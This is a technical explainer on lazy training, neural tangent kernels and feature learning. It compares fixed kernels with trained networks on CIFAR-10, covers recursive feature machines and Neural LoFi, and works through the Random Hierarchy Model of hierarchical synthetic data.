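Gradient descent turns any model into a weighted sum over its training examples, so finding such a sum is not evidence for or against the importance of learned features. A better test is to compare the accuracy of an ordinary network with that of a classifier of the same design whose measure of similarity is fixed before training. Very wide networks make this possible because, under a common scaling of the weights, their tangent kernel, which measures similarity between inputs, stays almost constant throughout training.

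### Why very wide networks train lazily

Take a network with one hidden layer of *m* units,

*f*(*x*) = (1/√*m*) Σⱼ *a*ⱼ σ(**w**ⱼ · *x*),

where σ is the units' non-linear function and the starting weights are random numbers of size about 1. The factor 1/√*m* keeps the starting output at a moderate size, since the *m* random contributions partly cancel. It also makes each weight's influence small: moving one weight by δ changes the output by about δ/√*m*. If training moves one weight in every unit by δ, each in the direction that helps, the changes add up to about √*m* × δ. Changing the output by 1 therefore takes a δ of only 1/√*m*, which is 0.01 for ten thousand units and 0.001 for a million. The network can fit its training data while every unit still responds to almost the same pattern as at the start, which is lazy training.

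The tangent kernel of this network is an average over the *m* units. With many random units, the average is close to a value that depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights. It stays close to that value during training because the weights hardly change. Researchers can therefore compute the kernel without building a network or using any labels.

A constant kernel also simplifies the sum over examples. Let **u** be the list of outputs on the *n* training examples, **y** their targets, and *H* the *n* × *n* matrix of similarities between training examples. For half the squared error, gradient flow gives d**u**/d*t* = −*H*(**u** − **y**). If *H* stays constant and the output starts at zero, the fully trained output on a new image is

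*f*(*x*) = **k**(*x*) · *H*⁻¹**y**,

where **k**(*x*) lists the similarities between *x* and the training examples. The list *H*⁻¹**y** holds one coefficient per example, the same for every new image, so this is a kernel machine in the strict sense. The path kernel is then just the tangent kernel multiplied by the training time. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a finite network can come as close to this formula as one likes. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. It requires enough width and a small enough starting output, and it holds with high probability over the random starting weights.

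According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), whether training is lazy in an infinitely wide network depends on how the starting weights, the learning rate (the step size) and the width scale together. Some scalings allow feature learning at any width. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) gives the example of the maximal update parametrization, which was developed for that purpose. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes that lazy networks lack features, and defines features for them that reflect correlations between data points and evolve during training. This disagreement is partly about the word "feature", but however the word is defined, a test of fixed similarity needs only a constant tangent kernel.

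### A kernel that changes during training

The smallest network with a changing kernel has two weights, *f*(*x*) = *uvx*. Its gradients with respect to *u* and *v* are *vx* and *ux*, so the tangent kernel of two inputs *x* and *x*′ is (*u*² + *v*²)*xx*′. Suppose the only training example is again *x* = 1 with target 2. Gradient flow gives d*u*/d*t* = (2 − *uv*)*v* and d*v*/d*t* = (2 − *uv*)*u*, which keeps *u*² − *v*² constant.

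If both weights start at 0.1, they both end at √2, and the factor *u*² + *v*² grows 200-fold, from 0.02 to 4. If *u* starts at 10 and *v* at 0, training only has to move *v* to about 0.2, and the factor grows from 100 to 100.08. The second run is lazy because *u* starts large, even though the network has only two weights.

Both runs end with *f*(*x*) = 2*x*, since the overall size of the kernel does not affect the final fit here. A changing kernel affects predictions when it stretches some directions more than others, which requires at least two input coordinates. Suppose *f* = *u*₁*v*₁*x*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂*x*₂ is trained on the single example (1, 0.5) with target 2. From the lazy start, with *u* and *v* in each pair set to 10 and 0, the products *uv* end at about 1.6 and 0.8, in proportion to the two coordinates. When all four weights start at 0.1, the first product grows faster, and this enlarges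 its part of the kernel, which speeds up its growth further. The products end at about 1.93 and 0.14.

Both models fit the training example exactly, but on the new example (0, 1) the lazy model outputs 0.8 and the feature-learning model outputs 0.14. By the end of training, the feature-learning model's kernel gives the first input about fourteen times as much weight as the second. This change in the kernel helps if the correct output depends only on the first input, but hurts if both inputs matter equally.

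### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Arora and colleagues found a way to compute the exact kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks, including those with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all image positions before the last layer. They compared these kernels with finite networks of the same design, with 3 to 21 layers and 1,024 channels (separate sliding patterns) per layer. Both methods used squared error and the original training images. The networks had no dropout, weight decay or batch normalisation, three common training aids that have no counterpart in the kernel. The best kernel, which had 11 layers and pooling, reached 77.43% accuracy, while the matching network reached 82.92%.

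A year later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network without pooling, and a convolutional network with global average pooling. They began with plain training at a small learning rate, then added common training practices to see which changed the comparison.

In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues computed the largest kernels by splitting the work across many machines. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold by augmentation, adding flipped, cropped or recoloured copies of the images. A kernel based on Myrtle, a ten-layer convolutional design with pooling, then reached 91.2% accuracy, the highest published for a pure kernel method at that time. They compare this with a 2020 result of 96.0% for a trained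 Myrtle network, also with augmentation.

| Design and conditions | Fixed kernel | Trained network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.1% | 47.8% | Lee and colleagues |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, no pooling | 66.6% | 56.7% | Lee and colleagues |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, pooling | 77.0% | 80.3% | Lee and colleagues |
| The same, with whitened images | 83.2% | 84.9% | Lee and colleagues |
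| Convolutional, 11 layers, pooling | 77.4% | 82.9% | Arora and colleagues |
| Myrtle, with augmentation | 91.2% | 96.0% | Adlam and colleagues |

Networks have since improved. The best of these kernels has an error rate of 8.8%, compared with 3.4% for the CoSwin network trained from scratch and about 1% for the best pretrained transformers.

The kernels still do much better than *k*-NN on raw pixels, which gets 35.4%. If images are treated as vectors of pixel values, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the two images' lengths and their dot product. It therefore uses the same pixel geometry as *k*-NN but reaches 58%. The improvement must come from how the kernel machine combines its examples. It calculates coefficients for all of them together instead of taking a vote among the closest few. Convolution and pooling add another 19 points, again without learned features.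 The pooled kernel compares patches at every position in one image with patches at every position in the other, so two images can remain similar when an object moves. This tolerance comes from the designers' choice of architecture.

### What else could explain the gap

Whether kernels or finite networks are more accurate depends on pooling. In Lee and colleagues' plain setting, the kernels were about ten percentage points more accurate than the finite networks for both designs without pooling. For the fully connected design, much of this gap came from the random starting weights, which make each finite network's predictions partly random. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different starting weights raised accuracy from 48% to 58%, matching the kernel.

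Depth also matters, at least without pooling. When Arora and colleagues increased the number of layers from 4 to 21, the accuracy of their unpooled networks rose from 60.2% to 75.6%, while that of the corresponding kernels fell from 65.5% to 64.1%. The extra layers helped only the networks, which could adapt them, as the hierarchy account predicts. With pooling, however, neither method gained much beyond six layers.

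Lee and colleagues found another drawback of lazy training in convolutional networks without pooling. These networks apply the same weights at every position, which ought to help them recognize an object that has moved. In the infinite-width limit, sharing weights has no effect on the output. When the team shifted the test images, a wide unpooled network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lost accuracy much more slowly.

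A kernel can trail a network partly because the raw pixels are badly scaled for it, rather than because the network learns features. Whitening, a fixed transformation that evens out the variation in different directions of pixel space, raised Lee and colleagues' pooled kernel by six points and the matching network by less than five. This reduced the network's lead from 3.3 points to 1.7.

Augmentation is harder to equalise. Networks usually get newly altered copies on every pass through the data, while a kernel machine must store each copy as another training example, and the number of similarities grows with the square of the number of examples. The largest kernel that Adlam and colleagues computed, for five million images, took up about 100 terabytes. They note that nobody knows exactly how much of the gap augmentation explains. One of their comparisons replaces augmentation with extra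 data from CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. With 1.6 million of these images, the Myrtle kernel reached 89.5% accuracy on held-out artificial images, and a ResNet18 trained on the same collection reached 89.4%. The accuracies are nearly equal, but the two designs differ, so the result does not isolate the effect of feature learning.

The learning rate also affects the gap, though it is not a nuisance variable in the same way. A larger learning rate together with weight decay raised the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' pooled network from 80.3% to about 83%. Both changes move the weights further from their starting values, so the network no longer matches a fixed kernel. They may help through feature learning, or by steering training towards solutions that generalise better for other reasons.

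A lead of two to six points in matched experiments is therefore only moderate evidence that learned features improve accuracy. The same experiments show that a similarity measure fixed in advance can achieve most of the accuracy of a network that learns features on CIFAR-10, if the architecture suits images. Testing whether ordinary training improves on that measure requires a more direct experiment.

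### Freezing the kernel partway through training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, kept the architecture and data the same and varied only the moment at which the kernel stopped changing. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, in the usual way for a chosen number of epochs, or passes through the training data. They then replaced the network with its linear approximation around the current weights,

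*f*(*x*) ≈ *f*₀(*x*) + ∇*f*₀(*x*) · Δ*w*,

where *f*₀ is the network at that moment and Δ*w* is any later change in the weights. From then on they trained only Δ*w*. The gradients ∇*f*₀ no longer change, so this second stage is training with a fixed tangent kernel. Freezing at epoch 0 gives the kernel of the untrained network, and freezing later gives a kernel that training has already shaped.

After only three to four epochs, the kernel's error was at least three times lower than the initial kernel's. The kernel needed 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of the training time, to essentially match the network after its full 200 epochs. This pattern held on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The kernel changed very quickly in the first few epochs, then more slowly at a steady rate, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

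Fort and colleagues also tested whether large steps alone explain the advantage of ordinary training. From each freezing point, they continued training the full network at the lowest learning rate that converged within 1,000 epochs. The full network still beat the linear approximation when the freezing point was in the first few epochs, but not when it was later. Large steps therefore cannot explain the whole early advantage. During those epochs, the features change in ways that a linear approximation misses even when the steps are small.

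The factor of three probably overstates the general advantage of learned kernels over fixed ones, because the initial kernel of a network of ordinary width is a noisy and usually worse version of the infinite-width kernel. Lee and colleagues' linearised pooled network, for example, reached about 70% accuracy, against 77% for the infinite-width kernel, largely because it trained extremely slowly. In the later results, the linear approximation begins with *f*₀, the output of a partly trained network, so its accuracy reflects what that network had already learned as well as the quality of its kernel.

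Even so, the experiment shows that the network learns the useful similarity during training. The result is also compatible with the distance account, because a fixed kernel describes training well after the early epochs. The network first learns a space in which the classes are easier to separate, and a kernel machine can then classify inputs in that space.

### Kernel machines that learn their own features

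If a kernel machine could adapt its own similarity measure, it would combine comparison with examples and feature learning in one simple procedure. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, built such a method, the recursive feature machine. Its kernel is

*K*(*x*, *z*) = exp(−γ‖*x* − *z*‖_*M*), with ‖*x* − *z*‖²_*M* = (*x* − *z*)ᵀ *M* (*x* − *z*),

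where γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance and the matrix *M* sets how much each direction in the input counts. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with *M* equal to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary straight-line distance.
2. Fit a kernel machine *f* to the training data using the current *M*.
3. Replace *M* with the average of ∇*f*(*x*)∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ over the training examples, then return to step 2.

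The gradients are with respect to the input, not the weights, so they measure how strongly the prediction reacts to a small change in each pixel. Suppose the first fit gives *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ for inputs with two coordinates. The gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, so *M* has a 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The distance between (0, 0) and (1, 5) is then 3, because the difference of 5 in the second coordinate is multiplied by zero. The next fit therefore compares examples only by their first coordinate.

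Radhakrishnan and colleagues arrived at this update by studying trained networks. They proposed that in each layer of a fully connected network, the matrix *W*ᵀ*W*, where *W* is the layer's weights, is proportional to the same average of gradients with respect to that layer's input. They proved this in several simplified settings and tested it in ordinary training. For four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer was at least 0.97. Across 12 face tasks, the most important direction in the recursive feature machine's *M* had a correlation above 0.99 with the most important direction in the network's first layer.

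In one experiment, a kernel machine was trained on 500 photographs of airplanes and 53 of trucks. Each image had a small star in the upper left corner, white for one class and black for the other. With the starting distance, the machine classified every training image correctly but only 55.8% of the images in a test set with equal numbers of each class. Repeating the update raised test accuracy to 100% as *M* concentrated on the star's pixels. The stored examples and the fitting rule stayed the same, so the improvement came from the change in distance. The machine was using the star's color as a shortcut and had learned nothing about trucks. A fully connected network learned the same shortcut, and its test accuracy rose from about 80% to 99.38% long after it had fitted the training images.

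On 121 tabular datasets, where the inputs are table columns instead of pixels, the recursive feature machine averaged 85.37% accuracy. The same kernel without feature learning averaged 83.76%, a fixed tangent kernel 82.70% and neural networks 79.37%. The learned distance added only 1.6 points on average, and these results are weak evidence about photographs. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) helps explain why the update works. It proves that when the target depends on only a few directions in the input, even a crude first fit can have gradients that reveal those directions. The update then amplifies those directions and leaves the others almost unchanged.

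The method's main limitation is that *M* acts directly on the input and does not build new features from earlier ones. It stretches or shrinks pixel space the same way everywhere, which corresponds to what a network's first layer learns.

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose Neural LoFi, a procedure that learns features using a new kernel at each layer. At each layer, it averages *y* **zz**ᵀ over the training examples, where **z** is the current representation and *y* is the label after centring. Suppose the labels are +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, with equally many of each. The resulting matrix then gives each direction a score equal to half the difference between the two classes' average squared activations. If the average is 4 for animals and 1 for vehicles, the score is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The method keeps the directions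 whose scores are largest in absolute value, passes the activations along them through a random non-linear layer, and repeats the search in the new representation. A linear classifier predicts the label from the final representation.

Dandi and colleagues derive this procedure as an approximation to the early stage of gradient descent from very small starting weights. It beat random features that do not adapt to the labels on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles). It also matched or beat ordinary gradient descent when data were scarce or training was short, though gradient descent overtook it with more data and more steps. Early in training, the directions a four-layer network learned increasingly overlapped with those Neural LoFi selected. In the convolutional version, the first layer produced colour and edge detectors, and the same feature became more selective in deeper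 layers.

The advantage of building features in stages is easier to calculate on artificial data. For one two-stage task with *d* input coordinates, Dandi and colleagues show that a fixed kernel needs on the order of *d*⁴ examples, while Neural LoFi needs about *d*^2.5. When *d* is 100, ignoring constant factors, the kernel needs a hundred million examples and Neural LoFi needs a hundred thousand. Their analysis suggests that recursive feature machines, even when stacked in layers, also need on the order of *d*⁴ examples for this task.

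## Experiments on synthetic data with a known hierarchy

No one knows which parts a network should find in a photograph, or how many steps are needed to combine the pixels into a label. It is therefore hard to tell whether a trained network outperforms a fixed kernel on CIFAR-10 because it builds features in stages. So some researchers train networks on synthetic data generated from a hierarchy they define. They know every part at every level and can check whether the network finds it.

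### The Random Hierarchy Model

In 2023 Cagnetta and colleagues introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, which several later papers build on. It generates each input from its label. A rule replaces the class label with a short string of high-level features, further rules replace each of these with a string of lower-level features, and the string that remains after the last round is the input. In a picture, these features would be the parts of an object and the parts of those parts. Five numbers fix the size of the task:

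- *n*_c, the number of classes
- *L*, the number of levels of rules
- *s*, the number of features that each rule writes
- *m*, the number of rules available for each class or feature
- *v*, the number of different features at each level

The rules themselves are random, but they stay the same for all the inputs of one task. No two classes or features may produce the same string, so every string has only one possible origin. A small task with *n*_c = 2, *L* = 2, *s* = 2, *m* = 2 and *v* = 3 could have these rules:

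```
class 1 → P Q  or  R P        P → a b  or  c a
class 2 → Q R  or  Q Q        Q → b b  or  a c
                              R → c c  or  b a
```

To generate an input of class 1, we pick one of its two rules, say R P. We then pick a rule for R, say b a, and one for P, say c a. The input is b a c a. The network receives these four symbols and the label, but not the hidden features R and P.

Cagnetta and colleagues call strings such as "a b" and "c a" synonyms, because both stand for P and exchanging them never changes the label. Replacing both halves of "b a c a" with their synonyms gives "c c a b", which is also in class 1 but differs from the original in all four positions. The string "b b c c" differs from the original in only two positions but is in class 2. Distance between raw inputs is misleading here for much the same reason as in the example of the bar and the dot.

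An input has *d* = *s*^*L* symbols. Generating it takes one choice of rule at the top, *s* choices at the next level, *s*² at the one after, and so on, which makes (*d* − 1)/(*s* − 1) choices in total. With *m* options for each choice, the number of possible inputs is

*P*_max = *n*_c × *m*^((*d* − 1)/(*s* − 1)).

The small task has 2 × 2³ = 16 inputs. In a larger task with *n*_c = *m* = *v* = 8, *s* = 2 and *L* = 3, each input has eight symbols and involves seven choices, giving 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. This equals the number of eight-symbol strings that an alphabet of eight allows, so every string is a valid input.

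This larger task rules out several other explanations for why networks learn from few examples. The data fill the whole input space, so their effective dimension is not low. The label depends on all eight positions, and changing one symbol often changes it. If a stored example differs from a new input in one symbol, the changed pair is a synonym of the original pair with probability 7/63, or one in nine. If it is not a synonym, the feature above it changes, and the same odds apply at the next level and again at the top. The two labels therefore agree with probability 1 − (8/9)³, or about 30%, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. A vote among all 56 strings that differ from the input in one symbol would be more accurate, but having all 56 available for every new input would require storing nearly every possible string.

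### How many examples networks need

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of different depths on increasing numbers of these inputs. They tested two-layer fully connected networks on tasks with *L* = *s* = 2. These networks needed a number of examples proportional to *P*_max, the total number of inputs the rules can generate, even to reduce their error to 70% of that of random guessing.

Convolutional networks with *L* + 1 layers did far better. Their error stayed high on small training sets and then fell steeply. Cagnetta and colleagues defined the sample complexity *P*\* as the number of examples at which the error drops below a tenth of the error of random guessing, which is a much stricter threshold. Across the tasks they tried, the result was close to

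*P*\* ≈ *n*_c × *m*^*L*,

whatever the size of the vocabulary. The table gives both quantities for *n*_c = *m* = *v* = 8 and *s* = 2.

| Levels *L* | Input length *d* | All possible inputs | *n*_c *m*^*L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | about 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 |

Each extra level squares the number of possible inputs but only multiplies the number of examples a deep network needs by eight. In this case, the deep network needs *n*_c × *d*³ examples, where *d* is the input length. This number grows as a power of *d* rather than exponentially, so the deep network avoids the curse of dimensionality. For shallow networks, the experiments at *L* = 2 support the claim that the number of examples needed is proportional to *P*_max. The rows for *L* = 3 and 4 are calculated by assuming the same proportionality.

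Depth mattered more than a layout that matched the data's hierarchy. Each filter in the convolutional networks covered exactly one group of *s* symbols, which helped them learn the task, but fully connected networks with enough layers learned it without this help. The fully connected networks needed roughly *s*^*L* times as many examples, for a total of about 33,000 when *L* = 3, or one in 512 of the possible inputs.

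### How the label reveals synonyms

A network that recognised synonyms could replace each group of *s* symbols with one code for the feature above it. This would shorten the input from *s*^*L* symbols to *s*^(*L*−1) and leave the same kind of task with one fewer level. In the example with *L* = 3, eight symbols would become four codes, then two, then one, which is the label.

The network never receives the hidden features, but it can identify synonyms from how often each string occurs with each class. The next table counts all 16 inputs of the small task by their last two symbols.

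| Last two symbols | Hidden feature | Inputs in class 1 | Inputs in class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b | P | 2 | 0 |
| c a | P | 2 | 0 |
| b b | Q | 2 | 2 |
| a c | Q | 2 | 2 |
| c c | R | 0 | 2 |
| b a | R | 0 | 2 |

Synonyms have identical counts because the label influences the string only through the hidden feature. Strings that are not synonyms usually have different counts because the rules are random.

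A single step of gradient descent can carry out this comparison. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that receives only the first group of symbols, with a separate input for each possible string. Each hidden unit *h* has one weight per string, and all these weights start at 1. The unit's output weights *a*, one per class, are random and stay fixed. Because the network's output starts at zero, the first step changes the weight for string μ in proportion to

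Σ_α *a*_(*h*,α) × [*N*(μ, α) − *N*(μ)/*n*_c] / *P*,

where *N*(μ, α) is the number of training examples of class α that begin with μ, and *N*(μ) is the number in all classes together. If two strings have the same counts, their weights change by the same amount in every unit. The hidden layer then gives both strings the same code.

In a small training set, chance variation in the counts hides the differences between classes. The size of training set that overcomes this follows from comparing two quantities:

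1. The signal is how much a string's frequency really varies from class to class. From a given class down to a given group of symbols there are *m*^*L* possible sequences of rules, and they end in *mv* different strings, so each string gets *m*^*L*/(*mv*) of them on average. If the sequences behave like independent draws, the actual number varies around this average by a relative amount of 1/√(*m*^*L*/(*mv*)).
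2. The noise is the sampling error in the counts. Among *P* training examples, about *P*/(*n*_c *mv*) belong to a given class and have a given string in that group, so the relative error is 1/√(*P*/(*n*_c *mv*)).

Signal and noise are equal when *P* = *n*_c *m*^*L*. The vocabulary size cancels, which explains why it made no difference in the experiments. In the example with *L* = 3, 512 sequences lead to 64 strings, an average of eight per string, so the signal is 1/√8, or about 35%. With 4,096 training examples, each combination of class and string occurs about eight times, so the noise is also about 35%. The noise exceeds 100% with 400 examples and falls to about 11% with 40,000. A longer calculation without the independence assumption gives the same threshold when the numbers of rules and classes are large.

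This argument covers one step of training on one group of symbols. A full deep network might solve the task in another way that happens to need as many examples, so Cagnetta and colleagues also looked inside the trained networks.

### Measuring what each layer ignores

Synonymic sensitivity measures how much a layer's representation of an input changes when every group at one level of the hierarchy changes to a random synonym. It is the average squared distance between the representations before and after the change, divided by the average squared distance between the representations of two unrelated inputs. A value of 1 means that exchanging synonyms moves the representation as far as switching to an unrelated input would, and 0 means that it does not move the representation.

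Cagnetta and colleagues measured how sensitive each layer's representation is to exchanging synonyms, using a four-layer convolutional network trained with *n*_c = *m* = *v* = 8 and *L* = 3. With enough training data, the representations became insensitive to exchanges of bottom-level synonyms from the second layer onwards, and to exchanges one level higher from the third. The first layer has to remain sensitive, because a weighted sum of the inputs cannot in general give the same value to eight unrelated strings. The sensitivities and the test error all fell at about the same training set size. For tasks of other sizes, the second layer's sensitivity curves coincided when plotted against the number of training examples divided by *n*_c *m*^*L*.

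Two inputs that share no symbols can thus have almost the same representation in the deep layers. A nearest-neighbour rule applied to these representations would label both inputs correctly, but only because the network has learned the features level by level.

Using distance explicitly can reduce the number of examples needed. The signal-to-noise argument above considers one class at a time, but comparing two strings by the distance between their codes combines the evidence from all classes. The signal then grows by a factor of *n*_c and the noise by only √*n*_c, so about √*n*_c × *m*^*L* examples should be enough, or roughly 1,450 instead of 4,096 in the example. Cagnetta and colleagues tested a procedure that takes one gradient step, groups the resulting codes with *k*-means (a standard distance-based clustering method), gives each cluster a new code and moves up a level. Its error curves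 fitted this lower number better. It remains an open question whether ordinary training of all layers together can do as well. The procedure compares parts of images with one another and never compares a new image with stored ones, so it does not match any of the usual claims that networks work by distance to training examples.

### Two controls: lazy training and missing correlations

In one control, Cagnetta and colleagues used the same convolutional architecture and data but switched to lazy training in the infinite-width limit, where the kernel stays fixed. For tasks with *L* = 2, the test error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs. On training sets much smaller than *n*_c *m*^*L*, the lazy and ordinary networks had similar errors, because a fixed convolutional kernel can also use correlations between single groups of symbols and the label.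 But it cannot turn those groups into new symbols and use correlations among them.

This is stronger evidence for feature learning than the small gaps between fixed kernels and matching networks on CIFAR-10. Those gaps also suggest that much of the information about a photograph's label is available without learned features, unlike in this data.

In the other control, the researchers chose the rules so that every string occurred equally often in every class, in every position and at every level. The hierarchy was intact, but no single part carried any information about the label. The simplest case is the parity problem, in which the label indicates whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Knowing all but one of the digits does not help predict the label. Deep convolutional networks with a layout that matched the hierarchy performed close to random guessing on such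 tasks, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when the vocabulary had more than two features. For a deep network to learn efficiently, the parts must therefore correlate with the label, in addition to the data being hierarchical.

### Theory before and after the model

The second control exposes a gap in an older explanation of why depth helps. In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) studied functions that consist of smaller functions with few inputs each, such as

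*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*₈) = *h*₇(*h*₅(*h*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *h*₂(*x*₃, *x*₄)), *h*₆(*h*₃(*x*₅, *x*₆), *h*₄(*x*₇, *x*₈))).

Poggio and colleagues asked how many units a network needs to approximate a function of *n* inputs to within an error ε, if the function has *r* well-behaved derivatives. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−*n*/*r*) units. If the function is composed of smaller functions with two inputs each, a deep network with the same structure needs on the order of (*n* − 1) × ε^(−2/*r*). For *n* = 8, *r* = 2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the network with one hidden layer needs 10,000 units and the deep network needs 70. The first figure is the best possible for smooth functions in general, though some compositional functions may need fewer units. They also showed that the deep network's advantage comes from the small number of inputs at each step, and that convolutional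 networks would have it even without using the same weights at every position.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. *Position* (2025), a later paper on what a theory of deep learning must include, proves that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is a composition of a manageable number of small functions. This includes parity, which we can compute by combining digits two at a time. If nearly every function of practical interest is compositional, this property cannot distinguish the functions networks learn easily from those they fail to learn, which makes it more important to know whether training finds the weights.

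In *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, Mossel (2016) studied learning from data generated much as DNA evolves, with each descendant copying its parent's sequence with random changes. Mossel proved that an efficient algorithm using correlations between features can recover the family tree and the labels. Mossel also proved that, in some settings, any algorithm that reduces the labelled data to simple counts does hardly better than guessing. The efficient algorithm is not a neural network, and Mossel states that these generative models are not suitable for classifying images.

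The idea of finding equivalent parts through their correlation with the label appeared in Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works* (2018). They trained convolutional networks one layer at a time, alternating gradient steps with clustering, and analysed the method for images generated level by level from a hierarchy of classes. On CIFAR photographs, the method was about as accurate as ordinary convolutional networks. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) then showed that layer-by-layer gradient descent can learn a tree-shaped logic circuit if each gate correlates with the circuit's final output. The random rules of Cagnetta and colleagues produce such correlations automatically.

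*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model itself. The network also learns one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each layer uses gradient descent to predict the label from the first group of symbols at its level, and its output approximates the probability of each class given that group. Synonyms get almost the same list of probabilities. Before the next layer learns, a fixed random transformation turns these lists into new codes whose dot products approximate a Gaussian kernel, so lists that are close together get nearly identical codes and lists that are far apart get codes at nearly right angles. Every level thus measures distance in a space that the levels below have learned.

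Ren and colleagues prove that errors do not build up from layer to layer and that a deep network can learn the task from about *m*^*L* examples, ignoring slower-growing factors. They assume that strings that are not synonyms have probability lists that differ by at least a minimum amount, and they verify this for one way of drawing the rules at random. They do not prove that shallow networks need exponentially more data, a claim that still rests on experiments and informal arguments. Their proof also uses a network that is built to match the known group size and trained one layer at a time, whereas practitioners normally train all layers together.

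### Features that can move

In the basic model, shifting all the symbols by one place would produce a completely different input, while shifting a photograph of a dog by one pixel leaves the label unchanged. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added this property with blank symbols. In their Sparse Random Hierarchy Model, each informative symbol sits somewhere in a small block with *s*₀ blanks. With *s*₀ = 1, the string b a can appear in four forms, where a dot marks a blank:

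```
b · a ·      b · · a      · b a ·      · b · a
```

Each hidden feature now has several synonyms, each with several arrangements, and all of them correlate with the label in the same way. A network that groups strings by this correlation should therefore learn to ignore small shifts and synonym exchanges at the same training set size. Tomasini and Wyart confirmed this by measuring the network's sensitivity to each. Both sensitivities fell at the training set size where the network learned the task. Standard image networks such as VGG and ResNet behaved the same way.

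The blanks increase the number of examples a network needs. For convolutional networks, Tomasini and Wyart measured an increase by a factor of about (*s*₀ + 1)², whatever the number of levels. For networks with the same layout but separate weights at each position, the factor was (*s*₀ + 1)^*L*, apart from a term that does not depend on the blanks. With one blank per symbol and five levels, these factors are 4 and 32. Networks with separate weights need more examples because a weight tied to one position receives a blank in most examples. Using the same weights everywhere avoids much of this increase, although it brought no advantage in the one-step argument for the basic model. Tomasini and Wyart could not explain why the convolutional factor is a square.

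The sparse model also reproduces a pattern that researchers had already found on CIFAR-10. Networks whose output changes less when a photograph is slightly deformed tend to have lower test error, and networks become less sensitive to these deformations as the training set grows. This agreement is only moderate evidence that the model describes images, because any network that learns to ignore irrelevant variation would probably show the same pattern.

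### Unequal rules, ambiguity and unknown boundaries

In the basic model, all rules are equally common, which is why the error falls so abruptly. In practice, error usually declines gradually, as a power of the number of examples. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) makes some rules much rarer than others at one level, where the *k*-th most common rule has a probability proportional to *k*^−(1+*a*). A network learns a rule of probability *f* only after about *v* × *m*^(*L*−1)/*f* examples. For *v* = *m* = 8 and *L* = 3, a rule with a probability of 10% takes about 5,000 examples, and a rule with a probability of 1% about 51,000.

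The error falls as *P*^(−*a*/(1+*a*)) once *P* is well above *v* × *m*^(*L*−1). If *a* = 1, four times as much data halves the error. The hierarchy determines how much data the network needs before it starts improving, and the rarity of the rules determines how fast it improves afterwards. Experiments with convolutional networks matched both predictions. A gradual learning curve on photographs is therefore compatible with a hierarchy but is not evidence for one, because a model that only memorises features of unequal frequency has the same exponent.

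Two further assumptions are that every group has the same length and that every string has only one possible origin. In real images, parts of objects vary in size, and a dark round patch could be a pupil, a wheel or a button. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) relaxes both assumptions in a version designed for language. Each rule produces either two or three symbols, so a learner must also work out where one group ends and the next begins. The same three symbols might come from one three-symbol rule or from a two-symbol rule followed by the start of another group.

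Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that infers the rules from correlations between the label and neighbouring pairs and triples of symbols. True pairs correlate more strongly with the label than accidental ones when the vocabulary is large, and the algorithm subtracts the misleading contribution of pairs before it looks for triples. With *m*₂ two-symbol rules and *m*₃ three-symbol rules per feature, both types equally likely, it needs on the order of

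8^(*L*−1) × *v* × *m*₃ × *m*₂^(*L*−1)

examples. The first factor, which is 64 for three levels, reflects how rarely the most informative arrangements occur when the layout varies. The growth is still polynomial in the typical input length.

Convolutional networks and transformers followed this scaling. A network with the two group sizes built in did too, but it needed far fewer examples than the transformer when the hierarchy had three levels. When many strings were compatible with more than one label, the convolutional networks approached the lowest loss any classifier could reach. The mechanism therefore does not require fixed boundaries or unambiguous strings. However, Parley and colleagues derived the formula for their algorithm and only conjecture that gradient descent does something similar. Their hierarchy also has the same number of levels in every branch, which is unlikely for a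 photograph that contains both a detailed face and a plain wall.

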